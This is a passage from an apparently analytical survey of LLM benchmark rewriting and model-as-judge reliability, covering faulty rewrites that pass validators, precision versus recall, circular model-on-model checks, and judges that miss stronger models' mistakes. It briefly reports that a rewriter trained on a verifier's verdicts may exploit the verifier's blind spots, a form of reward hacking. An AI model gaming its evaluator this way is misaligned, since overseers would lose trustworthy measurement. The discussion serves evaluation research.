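| Sentence ordering | Shuffles the sentences | 98.0% | 100% |
| Causal inference | Asks for the reason behind an event | 97.7% | 100% |
| Critical testing | Makes every original choice wrong | 96.9% | 100% |
| Negative transformation | Asks what will not happen | 85.4% | 98.8% |
| Reverse conversion | Asks what came before | 78.2% | 88.8% |
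| Scenario refinement | Makes a wrong choice the right one | 45.6% | 56.3% |

Scenario refinement is difficult because the rewriter has to invent a circumstance in which one particular wrong choice becomes the only correct one. The barbell example shows how easily a rewriter can fail at this.

Averaged over the seven types, Qwen2.5-Max passed about 86% of the time and SAGE about 92%. This comparison is fairer than the one with HellaSwag-Pro's 46% yield, but it is still biased towards SAGE. The verifier's verdict was the generator's reward, so training encouraged whatever the verifier would pass, including invalid variants that it failed to recognise. Qwen2.5-Max was not trained on the verifier's verdicts. Li and colleagues warn that a generator trained this way may exploit the verifier's blind spots.

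A human audit is therefore much better evidence. Li and colleagues checked 350 SAGE variants by hand, 50 of each type, and found 86.6% valid. They name scenario refinement and critical testing as the weaker types. The verifier also had trouble with scenario refinement, but it passed every critical testing variant in its own test. This is consistent with the verifier missing flaws in critical testing variants, although the audit cannot show whether the reward training made the problem worse.

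Even an example chosen for the paper has a flaw. In the original MMLU question, three people want to sell shares "to the public", and the answer is a corporation. The restatement drops those words, which were needed to rule out another choice, a professional corporation, since it also has shares.

Li and colleagues argue that a variant can miss its intended type and still be a challenging question. That is true if its answer key is right, but their overall figure does not separate variants of the wrong type from variants with a wrong key. They also found that seven models averaged about 41% on HellaSwag-Pro's variants and 34% on SAGE's. SAGE's questions may be harder, but wrong keys could also explain the gap, because they lower the score of a model that answers correctly. The seven models ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.857.

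The experiments cost about $284, compared with about $7,064 for the human annotation of HellaSwag-Pro. But SAGE depends on labels from that annotation project, and the $284 does not include them. SAGE therefore saves money for someone who already has such labels and wants more variants of the same types. Li and colleagues also used the trained models on MMLU without further training, but they report no separate audit of those variants.

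Human audits of the different rewriters gave the following results.

| Rewriter | Type of variant | Share that people judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained (Li and colleagues) | Mostly new task types | 13.4% |
| Five larger models, prompted (Singh and colleagues) | New story | 3.9%, after automatic checks |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted (Gill and colleagues) | New questions on the same passages | 27.2% (CondaQA), 11.3% (DROP) |
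| GPT-4o mini, prompted (Lunardi and colleagues) | Paraphrase | No audit |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted (Foster and colleagues) | Paraphrase | No rate reported |

The rewriters' tasks were too different to rank them by these percentages. The results still show that a very small model can write mostly valid variants if it has thousands of human-labelled examples to learn from. Using a small model with only a prompt is cheaper and more common, but these studies give no human-audited error rate for it.

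### Valid variants that are easier or harder

Gill and colleagues then compared the difficulty of generated and human-written questions. They kept only generated questions that one of them had judged valid, and had three people answer each question so they could remove the ambiguous ones. They gave both sets to seven models from six families. On DROP, the generated questions were easier for every model. On CondaQA they were easier for most, but Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the human-written set. The order of the models on CondaQA also changed, so an evaluator who used the generated questions could have ranked a different model first.

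The researchers who had compared the two kinds of question by eye did not expect this. They often preferred the generated versions, which followed the guidelines more closely. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler, and that the detailed prompts needed to make them valid may also have made them easier. Paraphrasing a question is less likely to make it easier than writing a new one, but it still could. Zhu and colleagues found plainer phrasing in up to 8% of GPT-4's rewrites of GSM8K and 12% of its rewrites of MMLU, although they judged that this did not really affect difficulty.

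Variants can also become harder, sometimes because of how evaluators select them. Singh and colleagues had three models answer each variant, and could then discard some or all of those on which all three agreed. Without this filter, the tested systems scored an average of 2.3 percentage points lower on the variants than on the original problems. The drop was 4.0 points with the moderate setting used for the main results and 12.0 points with the strictest. The researchers did not filter the original problems this way, so much of the larger drop probably comes from removing easy variants. The wording also made some variants harder. In one problem a shopper has $11 left, while in a variant she has 1% of her $1,100 left, which adds a step.

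Evaluators can look for such changes by giving both versions to a model that has seen neither. Zhu and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B before they leaked the test to it. Rewriting the questions changed its accuracy from 12.6% to 13.3% on GSM8K and from 45.7% to 44.0% on MMLU. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence because the model already failed about seven in eight of the original problems, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Accuracy on MMLU could fall further, but their detector suggested that Llama 2 had already seen some MMLU questions in training.

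## Why do rewrites that change the question pass the checks?

LALA's Milton and Kant rewrites both changed the question but passed the study's automatic checks. Other validators could easily miss such changes too, because the usual checks measure something simpler than meaning. Each invented rewrite below contains one small fault.

| Fault | Original | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | Muffins cost $3, and members get every second one free. Ana, a member, buys six. What does she pay? | Muffins cost $3, and members get every second one free. Ana buys six. What does she pay? | The key says $9, but most readers would now answer $18 |
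| Changed scope | Each of the four boxes holds 12 pens. How many pens are there? | The four boxes hold 12 pens. How many pens are there? | The key says 48, but the answer is now 12 |
| Added hint | Which planet has the shortest day? | Which planet, the largest in the solar system, has the shortest day? | The answer is still Jupiter, but the question is easier |
| Lost ambiguity | "Sam told Lee that he had been promoted." Who was promoted? | "Sam told Lee about his own promotion." Who was promoted? | The key says it could be either man, but now it is Sam |

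### Numbers, similarity and entailment

The check that takes the least compute compares the numbers in the two versions. It would catch a rewrite that changed 12 pens to 20, but it passes all four examples because none of them changes a number. It can also reject a good rewrite, such as one that replaces "30 minutes" with "half an hour".

Another common check compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with related meanings usually get similar lists. Evaluators calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings, a and b, as a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when a and b point in the same direction. They accept a rewrite if the similarity is above a chosen cut-off.

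This score covers the whole text, but an error may be in only a word or two. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that the size of an edit does not show whether it changed the meaning. When they had a model strengthen quantifiers in scientific claims (from "some" to "all", for example), sentence length changed by a median of only 3.2%. Valid rewrites, meanwhile, can differ widely from one another. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had models rewrite test questions in the style of 1,200 invented people. Rewrites of the same question had an average cosine similarity of 0.66. A cut-off strict enough to reject the pen example would probably reject many of these rewrites too. Neither study tested embedding similarity as a way to validate rewrites, so neither gives an error rate for it.

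Entailment is closer to what evaluators want to know. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The original muffin problem entails its rewrite, because the original contains everything in the rewrite. The rewrite doesn't entail the original, because it no longer says that Ana is a member. If a rewrite only adds a hint, it entails the original, but the original doesn't entail it. A check in one direction therefore misses either deletions or additions, so a validator needs to check both directions.

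Even a two-way check can miss that a rewrite has removed an ambiguity. If the checking model takes "he" to mean Sam, as many readers would, the two sentences about the promotion entail each other. The model can detect the change only if it also identifies the second reading.

### Asking a model directly

Evaluators can also ask a general-purpose model whether a rewrite is acceptable, but the result depends heavily on how they word the request. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchDrift, a tool that rewrites benchmark problems and counts how often a system's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Its validator, GPT-OSS 120B, judged whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the rewrite alone. This is a sensible test for the muffin and pen problems. But the planet question passes, because its answer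 is still Jupiter and the test does not cover difficulty.

BenchDrift probably accepted some rewrites that changed the answer. Its list of supposedly harmless edits includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which it applies to long problems. The most damaging edit turned a problem into a series of smaller questions, and the tested systems then failed 48.9% of the problems they had previously got right. In the published example, which asks for the total thickness of four books, Microsoft's Phi-4 solved the original but replied to the rewrite that it had too little information. The printed rewrite asks about the books but gives no thicknesses. It is abbreviated, so the omitted part may have included them, but if it didn't, Phi-4's reply was correct.

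*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined several checks on paraphrases that GPT-4.1-mini wrote of questions from four benchmarks. A filter first removed near-copies, defined as paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. It would have caught the muffin rewrite, but only because the wording was too similar. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a separate entailment model checked both directions. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions asked exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, which is good for an automatic process but leaves 2–8% in doubt.

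### Why the judge does not catch the fault later

As in LALA, the judge usually grades answers to the rewritten question against the old key, and it rarely has the original question. Suppose a system reads the muffin rewrite, assumes that Ana is not a member and answers $18. The judge marks this wrong because the answer in the key is $9. To catch the fault, the judge would have to solve the new question itself, choose its own solution over the key and have a way to report a bad question.

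Rewrites are meant to expose memorisation, but an invalid one can favour a system that has memorised the test. That system may recognise the muffin problem, answer $9 from memory and get full marks, while a system that reads the new question carefully gets none.

A verifier can judge much better whether a rewrite has changed the question if it sees both versions. *Automatic Robustness Stress Testing of LLMs as Mathematical Problem Solvers* (Hou, Xiao et al., 2025) introduces AR-Checker, which rewrites a problem up to 15 times to find a version that the tested system gets wrong. Its verifier receives the original question, the answer key, the rewrite and the system's answer, and decides whether the core meaning survived and whether the answer is wrong. Three graduate annotators checked 150 of the failures accepted by each of two verifiers. They judged 98.0% valid for Qwen2.5 32B (3 mistakes)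 and 90.7% for GPT-4o-mini (14 mistakes).

Those rates may not hold for stronger systems. AR-Checker keeps rewriting a question until the system being tested fails, and a broken question can easily make a system fail. Many of the systems that Hou and colleagues tested were small and often failed sound rewrites too. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, failed at least one rewrite for 94% of the GSM8K problems it had originally solved. If a system almost never failed sound questions, broken questions that the verifier missed would make up a larger share of its reported failures.

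### Do stronger models notice changes of meaning?

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges respond to the right changes. Their judges rated whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, and the researchers then edited the claims. They used two measures:

S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

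S and R have to be read together because a useless judge can get a perfect score on either one. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

The irrelevant edits changed a claim's formatting, formality or word order. Some of the relevant edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked them for graded scores and set the cut-offs so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. On average, the seven judges then kept their verdict after about 95% of irrelevant edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only about 32% of relevant ones (R = 0.319). Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

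These numbers are more convincing because three human annotators decided which edits were relevant, labelling every pair without knowing which sentence had been edited. They also found that some edits meant to be harmless were not. The model writing these edits had added phrases such as "as is well known", which claim something that the original did not. A second model was supposed to screen out such changes, but in one batch of 46, a majority of the annotators found a change in the strength of the claim 67.4% of the time. Revising the rewriter's instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a simple program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases cut the rate to 10.9%.

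The study is only indirect evidence about validators. It edited the material being judged, which was not benchmark questions, and its judges rated claims for exaggeration rather than deciding whether two versions meant the same thing. Comparing two versions directly may well be easier. All seven judges were also small or inexpensive models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. Scout has 109 billion parameters, but Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion, reached 0.447, so size predicted R poorly even within this group.

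The judges tested in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) included some costlier models. The paper's tool rewrites an answer so that it deserves the opposite grade, then checks whether the judge changes its verdict. On average, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick gave the correct new grade 63.3% of the time on HarmBench, a test of harmful content, and 50.0% of the time on FORTRESS, a test of misuse risks. For a yes-or-no grade, 50% is no better than guessing. But each benchmark had only about ten answers, so a single answer can move a judge's result by up to ten points.

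In another test, the researchers planted rule violations in 16 records of AI agents at work. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14, while Claude Opus 4.5, the most expensive judge in the study, caught 11. A difference of three records is too small to rank the judges, but it is no evidence that paying more solves the problem. The newest and strongest models may do better, but neither study tested them.

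### What high precision leaves out

In other results, models appear to be excellent at finding faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions of GSM8K, with the answer keys and several models' responses, and asked it to flag invalid questions. It did so with 98% precision.

Precision is the share of flagged questions that are really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty questions that get flagged. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are faulty and a validator flags ten, all correctly. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is only 33%, and 20 faulty questions stay in the test. Precision doesn't measure how many faulty questions a validator misses, and Truong, Tu and colleagues do not report o1's recall.

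Most of the faults in the sample were also unlike a missing constraint. People judged about 30 of the 100 questions invalid, and 93.3% of those had a grading problem. In one GSM8K question, for example, the automatic grader had rejected "$7.00" because the key said "$7". Only about two questions had ambiguous wording or a wrong key. A model can spot a formatting mismatch by looking at the responses, so the 98% figure is very weak evidence about whether it would notice a missing constraint.

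Recall is hard to measure because it requires a complete list of the faults. Earlier reviewers had labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and an expert working with Truong, Tu and colleagues found another 16. One practical alternative is to write faulty rewrites like the four at the start of this section, mix them in with the others and count how many of the planted ones the validator rejects. This gives the recall only for the types of fault the evaluator thought to include.

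Truong, Tu and colleagues also used the pattern of answers to look for faulty questions. Models that do well on the whole test should usually do better on each question, so a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass is suspicious. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked in slang for a story about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about birds got better safety scores. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and found that up to 84% of a benchmark's 50 were invalid.

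This method could help with rewrites because it doesn't rely on a model to interpret the question. But no single statistical signal found every known fault in GSM8K, and the researchers recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models. The method also can't detect a faulty rewrite that every system gets wrong, because that question doesn't separate strong systems from weak ones.

### When models check models

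A check is circular if it relies on the same source as the thing it is checking. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts. The test required pairs of instructions with the same meaning, and a model-based check approved every pair. But the checking models had used the program that generated the pairs, and its tests, instead of judging the pairs as written. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this circular and do not rely on the result. They used fixed rules to check that both instructions offered the same answers and that "YES" always meant the same thing. They also published all the templates, but acknowledge that nobody has independently scored the pairs for equivalence.

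The researchers had good reason to check what "YES" meant, because in an earlier version of the benchmark one template asked whether a response contained errors and another asked whether it was accurate. A judge that correctly answered "YES" to one and "NO" to the other appeared to contradict itself. The apparent rate of inconsistency was almost the same for every judge, which suggested that the test was at fault.

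BenchDrift has a less obvious form of the problem. Thakur, An and colleagues repeated their experiment with different models as rewriter, validator and judge. The ranking of the tested systems by fragility hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98, but the size of the effect changed more. Rewriting broke a correct answer on 45.9% of problems in the main experiment, and on 36.2% with the same rewriter but with Mistral Large as both validator and judge. About a fifth of the original effect therefore depended on which models did the checking.

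Thakur, An and colleagues say that swapping the models shows that the models agree with one another, not that they agree with people, and that they could all miss the same errors. They did not have people check the validator or the judge. They also found that the tested systems largely agreed on which types of edit did the most damage, and concluded that the fragility comes from the wording rather than the system. But the systems would also agree if some types of edit often broke the question. The reversed template in *JudgeSense* is a reason to rule out broken questions first.

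Disagreement between models is still useful for finding doubtful items. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B check whether each rewritten passage still contained the information needed for the correct answers. The models agreed on about 85% of items. The researchers put the other 15% in a "disagreement region" and used it to draw error bars, which show how much a score could change depending on which checker was right.

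Adding disputed rewrites lowered the scores about 88% of the time. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues conclude that their main results, which exclude them, understate the effect of writing style. But the scores may also have fallen because disputed rewrites had lost necessary information more often than the others. The error bars do not account for rewrites that both models wrongly accepted, and some shared mistakes are likely because the same two models also wrote the rewrites.

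### How much gets through

Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 variants and 10% of them are invalid. The validator rejects 60% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones.

| | Written | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Invalid | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 | 895 |

Of the 895 accepted variants, 40 are invalid, or about 4.5%. In general, if p is the share of variants that are invalid, d the share of those that the validator rejects and e the share of valid ones that it rejects, the invalid share of the accepted set is

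p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

These rejection rates are close to those of SAGE's verifier.

Suppose a system answers 95% of valid variants correctly, but its answers match the old key on only 20% of the invalid ones. Its score on the accepted set is (855 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.20) / 895, or about 91.6%. An evaluator who compared this with 95% on the original questions would report that rewording lowered the system's score by 3.4 points, even though the system in this example is not sensitive to wording at all.

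Many published effects are about this large. The 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on GSM8K scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the rewordings than on the original questions. Most of the drop disappeared when the researchers took each model's most common result for each question. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the originals, 89.7% on average across rewordings and 93.6% by most common result. One bad paraphrase among several good ones would have this effect, but so would an occasional mistake on a good paraphrase.

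Invalid variants also make strong systems look more fragile than weak ones. A weaker system that gets 60% of valid variants and 20% of invalid ones right would lose only 1.8 points on the same accepted set. Thakur, An and colleagues report a similar pattern in BenchDrift. Whenever a system scored above 60% on the original questions, rewriting changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. But strong systems have more correct answers to lose even when every rewrite is valid, so the pattern alone does not show that the rewrites were faulty.

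A second validator with the same error rates would cut the share of invalid rewrites from 4.5% to about 1.9% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but would not reduce it at all if it made exactly the same mistakes. With two language models, the reduction will usually be somewhere in between, and an evaluator can measure it only by having people check a sample of the rewrites that both models accepted.

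The remaining invalid rewrites matter most when a score depends on the worst result. BenchDrift's worst-case score counts a problem as solved only if the system answers the original and every rewrite correctly, and each problem had about 20 rewrites on average. If 1% of accepted rewrites were invalid and they were spread at random, about 18% of problems with 20 rewrites would include at least one. If 4.5% were invalid, about 60% of those problems would. Phi-4's score on GSM8K fell from 93.4% on the original wording to 38.2% in the worst case, and without a human check of the rewrites there is no way to tell how much of that drop comes from Phi-4's errors and how much from invalid rewrites.

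## Can a model grade an answer it could not have produced?

Without a reference answer, a judge has to decide for itself whether an answer is right. A judge that could not have solved the question can still do this if checking an answer is easier than finding one, which depends on the task. Even a powerful computer may be unable to find the prime factors of a very large number, but any computer can multiply two proposed factors and check whether they give that number. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions factoring as an example of this difference, which researchers call verification asymmetry.

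### From Sudoku to literary criticism

A completed Sudoku has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. A judge that cannot solve the puzzle can still look for repeated digits and confirm that the printed clues have not changed. These checks require care but no insight, and they are enough to determine whether the answer is right.

A factual question offers no such test. If a system gives 1648 as the year of a treaty, a judge that doesn't know the date can only consider whether it sounds plausible. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) contains an extreme case, in which questions about solar cells ask for statistics from a particular collection of sources that a judge cannot work out from the question. Without the reference answers, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of correct answers, and two judges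 with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

A long proof falls in between. A judge can check whether each line follows from earlier ones without having thought of the proof's main idea. But if the proof omits a case, there is no faulty line to find, and the judge has to work out what the proof should have covered. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B was about as good as the far more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass, although another cheap judge, Gemma, was six points worse than Opus. The cheap judges did less well at grading proof quality, with rank correlations with human scores of 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.715 for Opus. One fatal error fails a proof, while a graded score also depends on how serious each gap is. These results are evidence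 for unaided checking only to the extent that the judges had no reference solution.

Critics have no agreed test for a literary interpretation. A judge can check that the quotations are accurate, but critics may not be able to write down the standards for a good reading. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) offers evidence by analogy, from people's preferences on maths and programming forums. Judges scored the forum answers against written criteria, but a model trained directly on people's choices predicted those choices better than those scores did. Combining seven judges' scores added only about half a point of AUC, roughly a tenth of the remaining gap. Changing the judge could not close the gap because the criteria left out part of what people wanted. Written criteria for literary criticism probably leave out at least as much.

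A Sudoku is easy to check because the puzzle comes with a complete test of the answer, and applying that test is easier than finding the answer. A proof comes with part of such a test, a factual question comes with none, and people may not even agree on how to test an interpretation.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared tasks in this way. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, competition maths and factual questions, and had models check one another's answers without a reference. Their main measure was

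gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If 60% of a system's answers are right, and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Mathematical and logical tasks had the largest gains, as we would expect from the argument.

### When the judge has to solve the question

If a question has one short answer and supplies no test, a judge may have to solve it and compare results. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) builds a mathematical model of judging on this assumption. In a simple version, a question has k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability c, and it passes an answer only if it matches its own. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers and are unrelated to the system's mistakes, then

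true positive rate = c

false positive rate = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

On four-choice questions, a judge that solves 70% of them passes 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it solves only 25%, the same as guessing, both rates are 25% and its verdicts carry no information.

A judge can do worse than chance, as Zhou and colleagues saw on hard reasoning problems, some of which had only three choices. On a three-choice problem, a judge that always picks a wrong choice fails every correct answer and passes half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong choices and it sometimes picks the same one as the system.

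When there are very many possible answers, the formula gives a false positive rate close to zero. A weak judge would then be too strict, because it would fail every correct answer it could not find itself but hardly ever pass a wrong one. Claude Opus came fairly close to this on the solar-cell questions, where the published figures imply that it passed about 11% of the wrong answers and rejected nearly a third of the correct ones.

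Most judges err in the opposite direction, by passing too many answers. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question. The share of answers each judge passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A real judge also reads the system's reasoning, which can mislead it. Wrong answers misled GPT-4 in this way on Zheng and colleagues' maths questions. The judge and the system may also tend to make the same mistakes, which the simple model rules out.

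### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* tests whether judges can tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. It draws on exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems, all with known answers or automatic tests. GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered each question several times. The benchmark keeps the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. GPT-4o-mini was used to remove responses that the automatic checker had failed only because of their format. The final set has 350 pairs.

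The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so their style is similar and a judge gains little by preferring polished writing. If two different models had written them, a judge could have scored well just by favouring the better model's style.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a basic prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. The researchers described the lower score as no better than random guessing, but that depends on how a judge guesses. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders. To be marked right, it had to prefer the correct response both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would score only 25%. A judge that made the same choice in both orders, but for reasons unrelated to correctness, would be expected to score 50%.

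The test was also unusually hard for GPT-4o, because it included only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell by less than three points.

These results are now out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, had reached 80.9%. The leading models of 2026 probably do better, since they can solve many more of the underlying questions. But a high score on these pairs would show only that a judge can catch GPT-4o's mistakes. Evaluators would have to build new pairs from a 2026 model's answers to test whether the judge can catch that model's mistakes.

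The researchers also had models solve the questions directly. The table shows three of the four models they tested.

| Model | All questions: solved / judged correctly | Maths: solved / judged correctly | Coding: solved / judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

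Overall, models that solved more of the questions also judged more of the pairs correctly, and the two percentages were close. They are not directly comparable, because a judge chooses between two responses, one of which is right, while a solver has to find the answer among up to ten choices or write it from scratch. If checking were much easier than solving, the models should have scored much higher as judges.

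The judges were ahead in maths but far behind in coding, where they could only read the programs. The researchers knew which programs were correct because they had run them on test cases, which is easier than checking a program by reading it.

### Better solvers, but not question by question

Lin and colleagues came to a different conclusion from the JudgeBench researchers. They had 11 judges grade answers by three smaller models on 21 tasks, one answer at a time. As in JudgeBench, models that were better at solving the tasks were usually better judges. But on individual questions, they found only a weak link between solving a question and grading an answer to it correctly.

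For each question, they recorded whether the judge solved it (G), whether the judge graded the system's answer correctly (J) and whether the system's answer was right (A). The partial correlation between G and J removes the influence of A:

r(G,J|A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

This correction matters because judges tend to be lenient. On an easy question, the judge and the system are both likely to answer correctly, and a judge that passes nearly every answer will then grade the system's answer correctly too. Solving and grading would appear linked even if the judge never used its own solution. After the correction, 25 of the 33 correlations in Lin and colleagues' main results were below 0.3, and none was above 0.5.

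Models that solve more questions can be better judges overall, even if each model is only slightly more accurate at grading the questions it solved than the rest. Suppose one judge solves 80 of 100 questions, and grades 82% of answers correctly on those it solved and 78% on the others. A second judge solves 50 questions, and its corresponding grading accuracies are 62% and 58%. The first judge is much more accurate overall, at about 81% compared with 60%, but for either judge, the correlation between solving a question and grading it correctly is only about 0.04. Skill at solving is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a judge, but a judge's ability to solve a particular question is a poor reason to trust its verdict on that question.

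The judges in Lin and colleagues' study struggled mainly to catch wrong answers. Even on MMLU-Pro questions they had solved themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% at grading wrong answers. Most of the judges were stronger than the systems they graded, so the study is only indirect evidence about weak judges.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a clearer link between repairing an answer and judging it on individual questions. Its experiments damaged answers and then had models try to repair them, with or without user feedback. Judging accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on questions where a model needed the feedback than on those where it could repair the answer without it. The judge had to choose between two versions of an answer, so it could not do well just by being lenient.

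How closely skill at solving tracks skill at checking also depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by how often a group of 15 models solved them. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's skill at solving correlated above 0.9 with its skill at checking. On hard maths problems, being better at solving soon stopped improving a model's checking. In one group of these, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, but they were almost equally good at checking answers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly everything, yet their checking accuracy differed by about ten points, because subtle mistakes in someone else's solution were still hard to find.

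### Making the judge answer first

Lin and colleagues also gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. This raised the correlation between solving and grading by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 correlations were now above 0.5. The method almost guarantees a higher correlation, since a judge that compares everything with its own answer will usually grade correctly when that answer is right and incorrectly when it is wrong. The higher correlation makes a judge's errors easier to predict but does not show that the judge makes fewer of them.

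On MMLU-Pro, this method improved the judges' grading only if they could solve more than about half of the questions themselves. Weaker judges graded worse with it because they marked correct answers wrong when those answers contradicted their own incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other tests. An evaluator can estimate it by having the judge answer a sample of questions with known answers. The method is likely to make grading worse when the judge is much weaker than the system under test.

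A judge that reasons before giving a verdict can check the answer in front of it without committing to a solution of its own. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on pairs of responses, with and without reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points on average and less than doubled the computation. On a set of difficult chat responses, that model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 46.6% on the same set even with reasoning, below the 50% expected from guessing.

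### Why stronger systems' mistakes are harder to find

Most studies of judges use answers from one system or a mixture of several, so they cannot separate the judge's ability from the answering system's. Zhou and colleagues varied the two independently by having 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o each check answers from all 15 models on more than 4,000 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

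Judges recognised correct answers fairly well whichever model had written them. They were less reliable on hard problems, often because they made mistakes when trying to solve the problem themselves. In a sample from the hardest problems, GPT-4o made such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

How often judges caught wrong answers depended heavily on which model had written them. On maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B wrongly passed 32% of the incorrect solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but 83% of those by Qwen3 32B, a strong one. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. This comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so the pattern cannot be explained by strong models failing only on the hardest problems.

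Weak and strong models made different kinds of mistakes. A weak model often contradicts itself, makes basic arithmetic errors or never reaches a final answer, and a judge can notice any of these without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to miss a case near the beginning and then reason correctly from there, so the judge sees a well-organised solution with a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for the obvious kinds of error in nearly 99,000 incorrect solutions and found that they were rarer in those from stronger models.

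Some strong models also look for mistakes before they answer. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can notice, only those it can't notice remain, and a similar model may well miss them too. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, somewhat more when it checked those of a related model, and most when the two models came from different families.

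A stronger system still makes fewer mistakes, so fewer may go undetected. Suppose a weak system gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the judge misses 32% of those, while a strong system gets 10 wrong and the judge misses 83%. The judge passes 16 wrong answers from the weak system and about eight from the strong one. But it catches only one or two of the strong system's 10 mistakes, so it is nearly useless for finding out what that system gets wrong.

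Using a better judge did not help much with the strongest systems. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B shrank as the systems they judged grew stronger. This happened because GPT-4o was also missing the mistakes, so it is not a good reason to choose the cheaper judge. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length showed the same decline on answers from stronger systems. All of these judges predate 2026, and a current one would probably catch many of the mistakes that GPT-4o missed. But the systems being judged have also improved, so current judges may still miss many of their mistakes.

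### When stronger models argue before the judge

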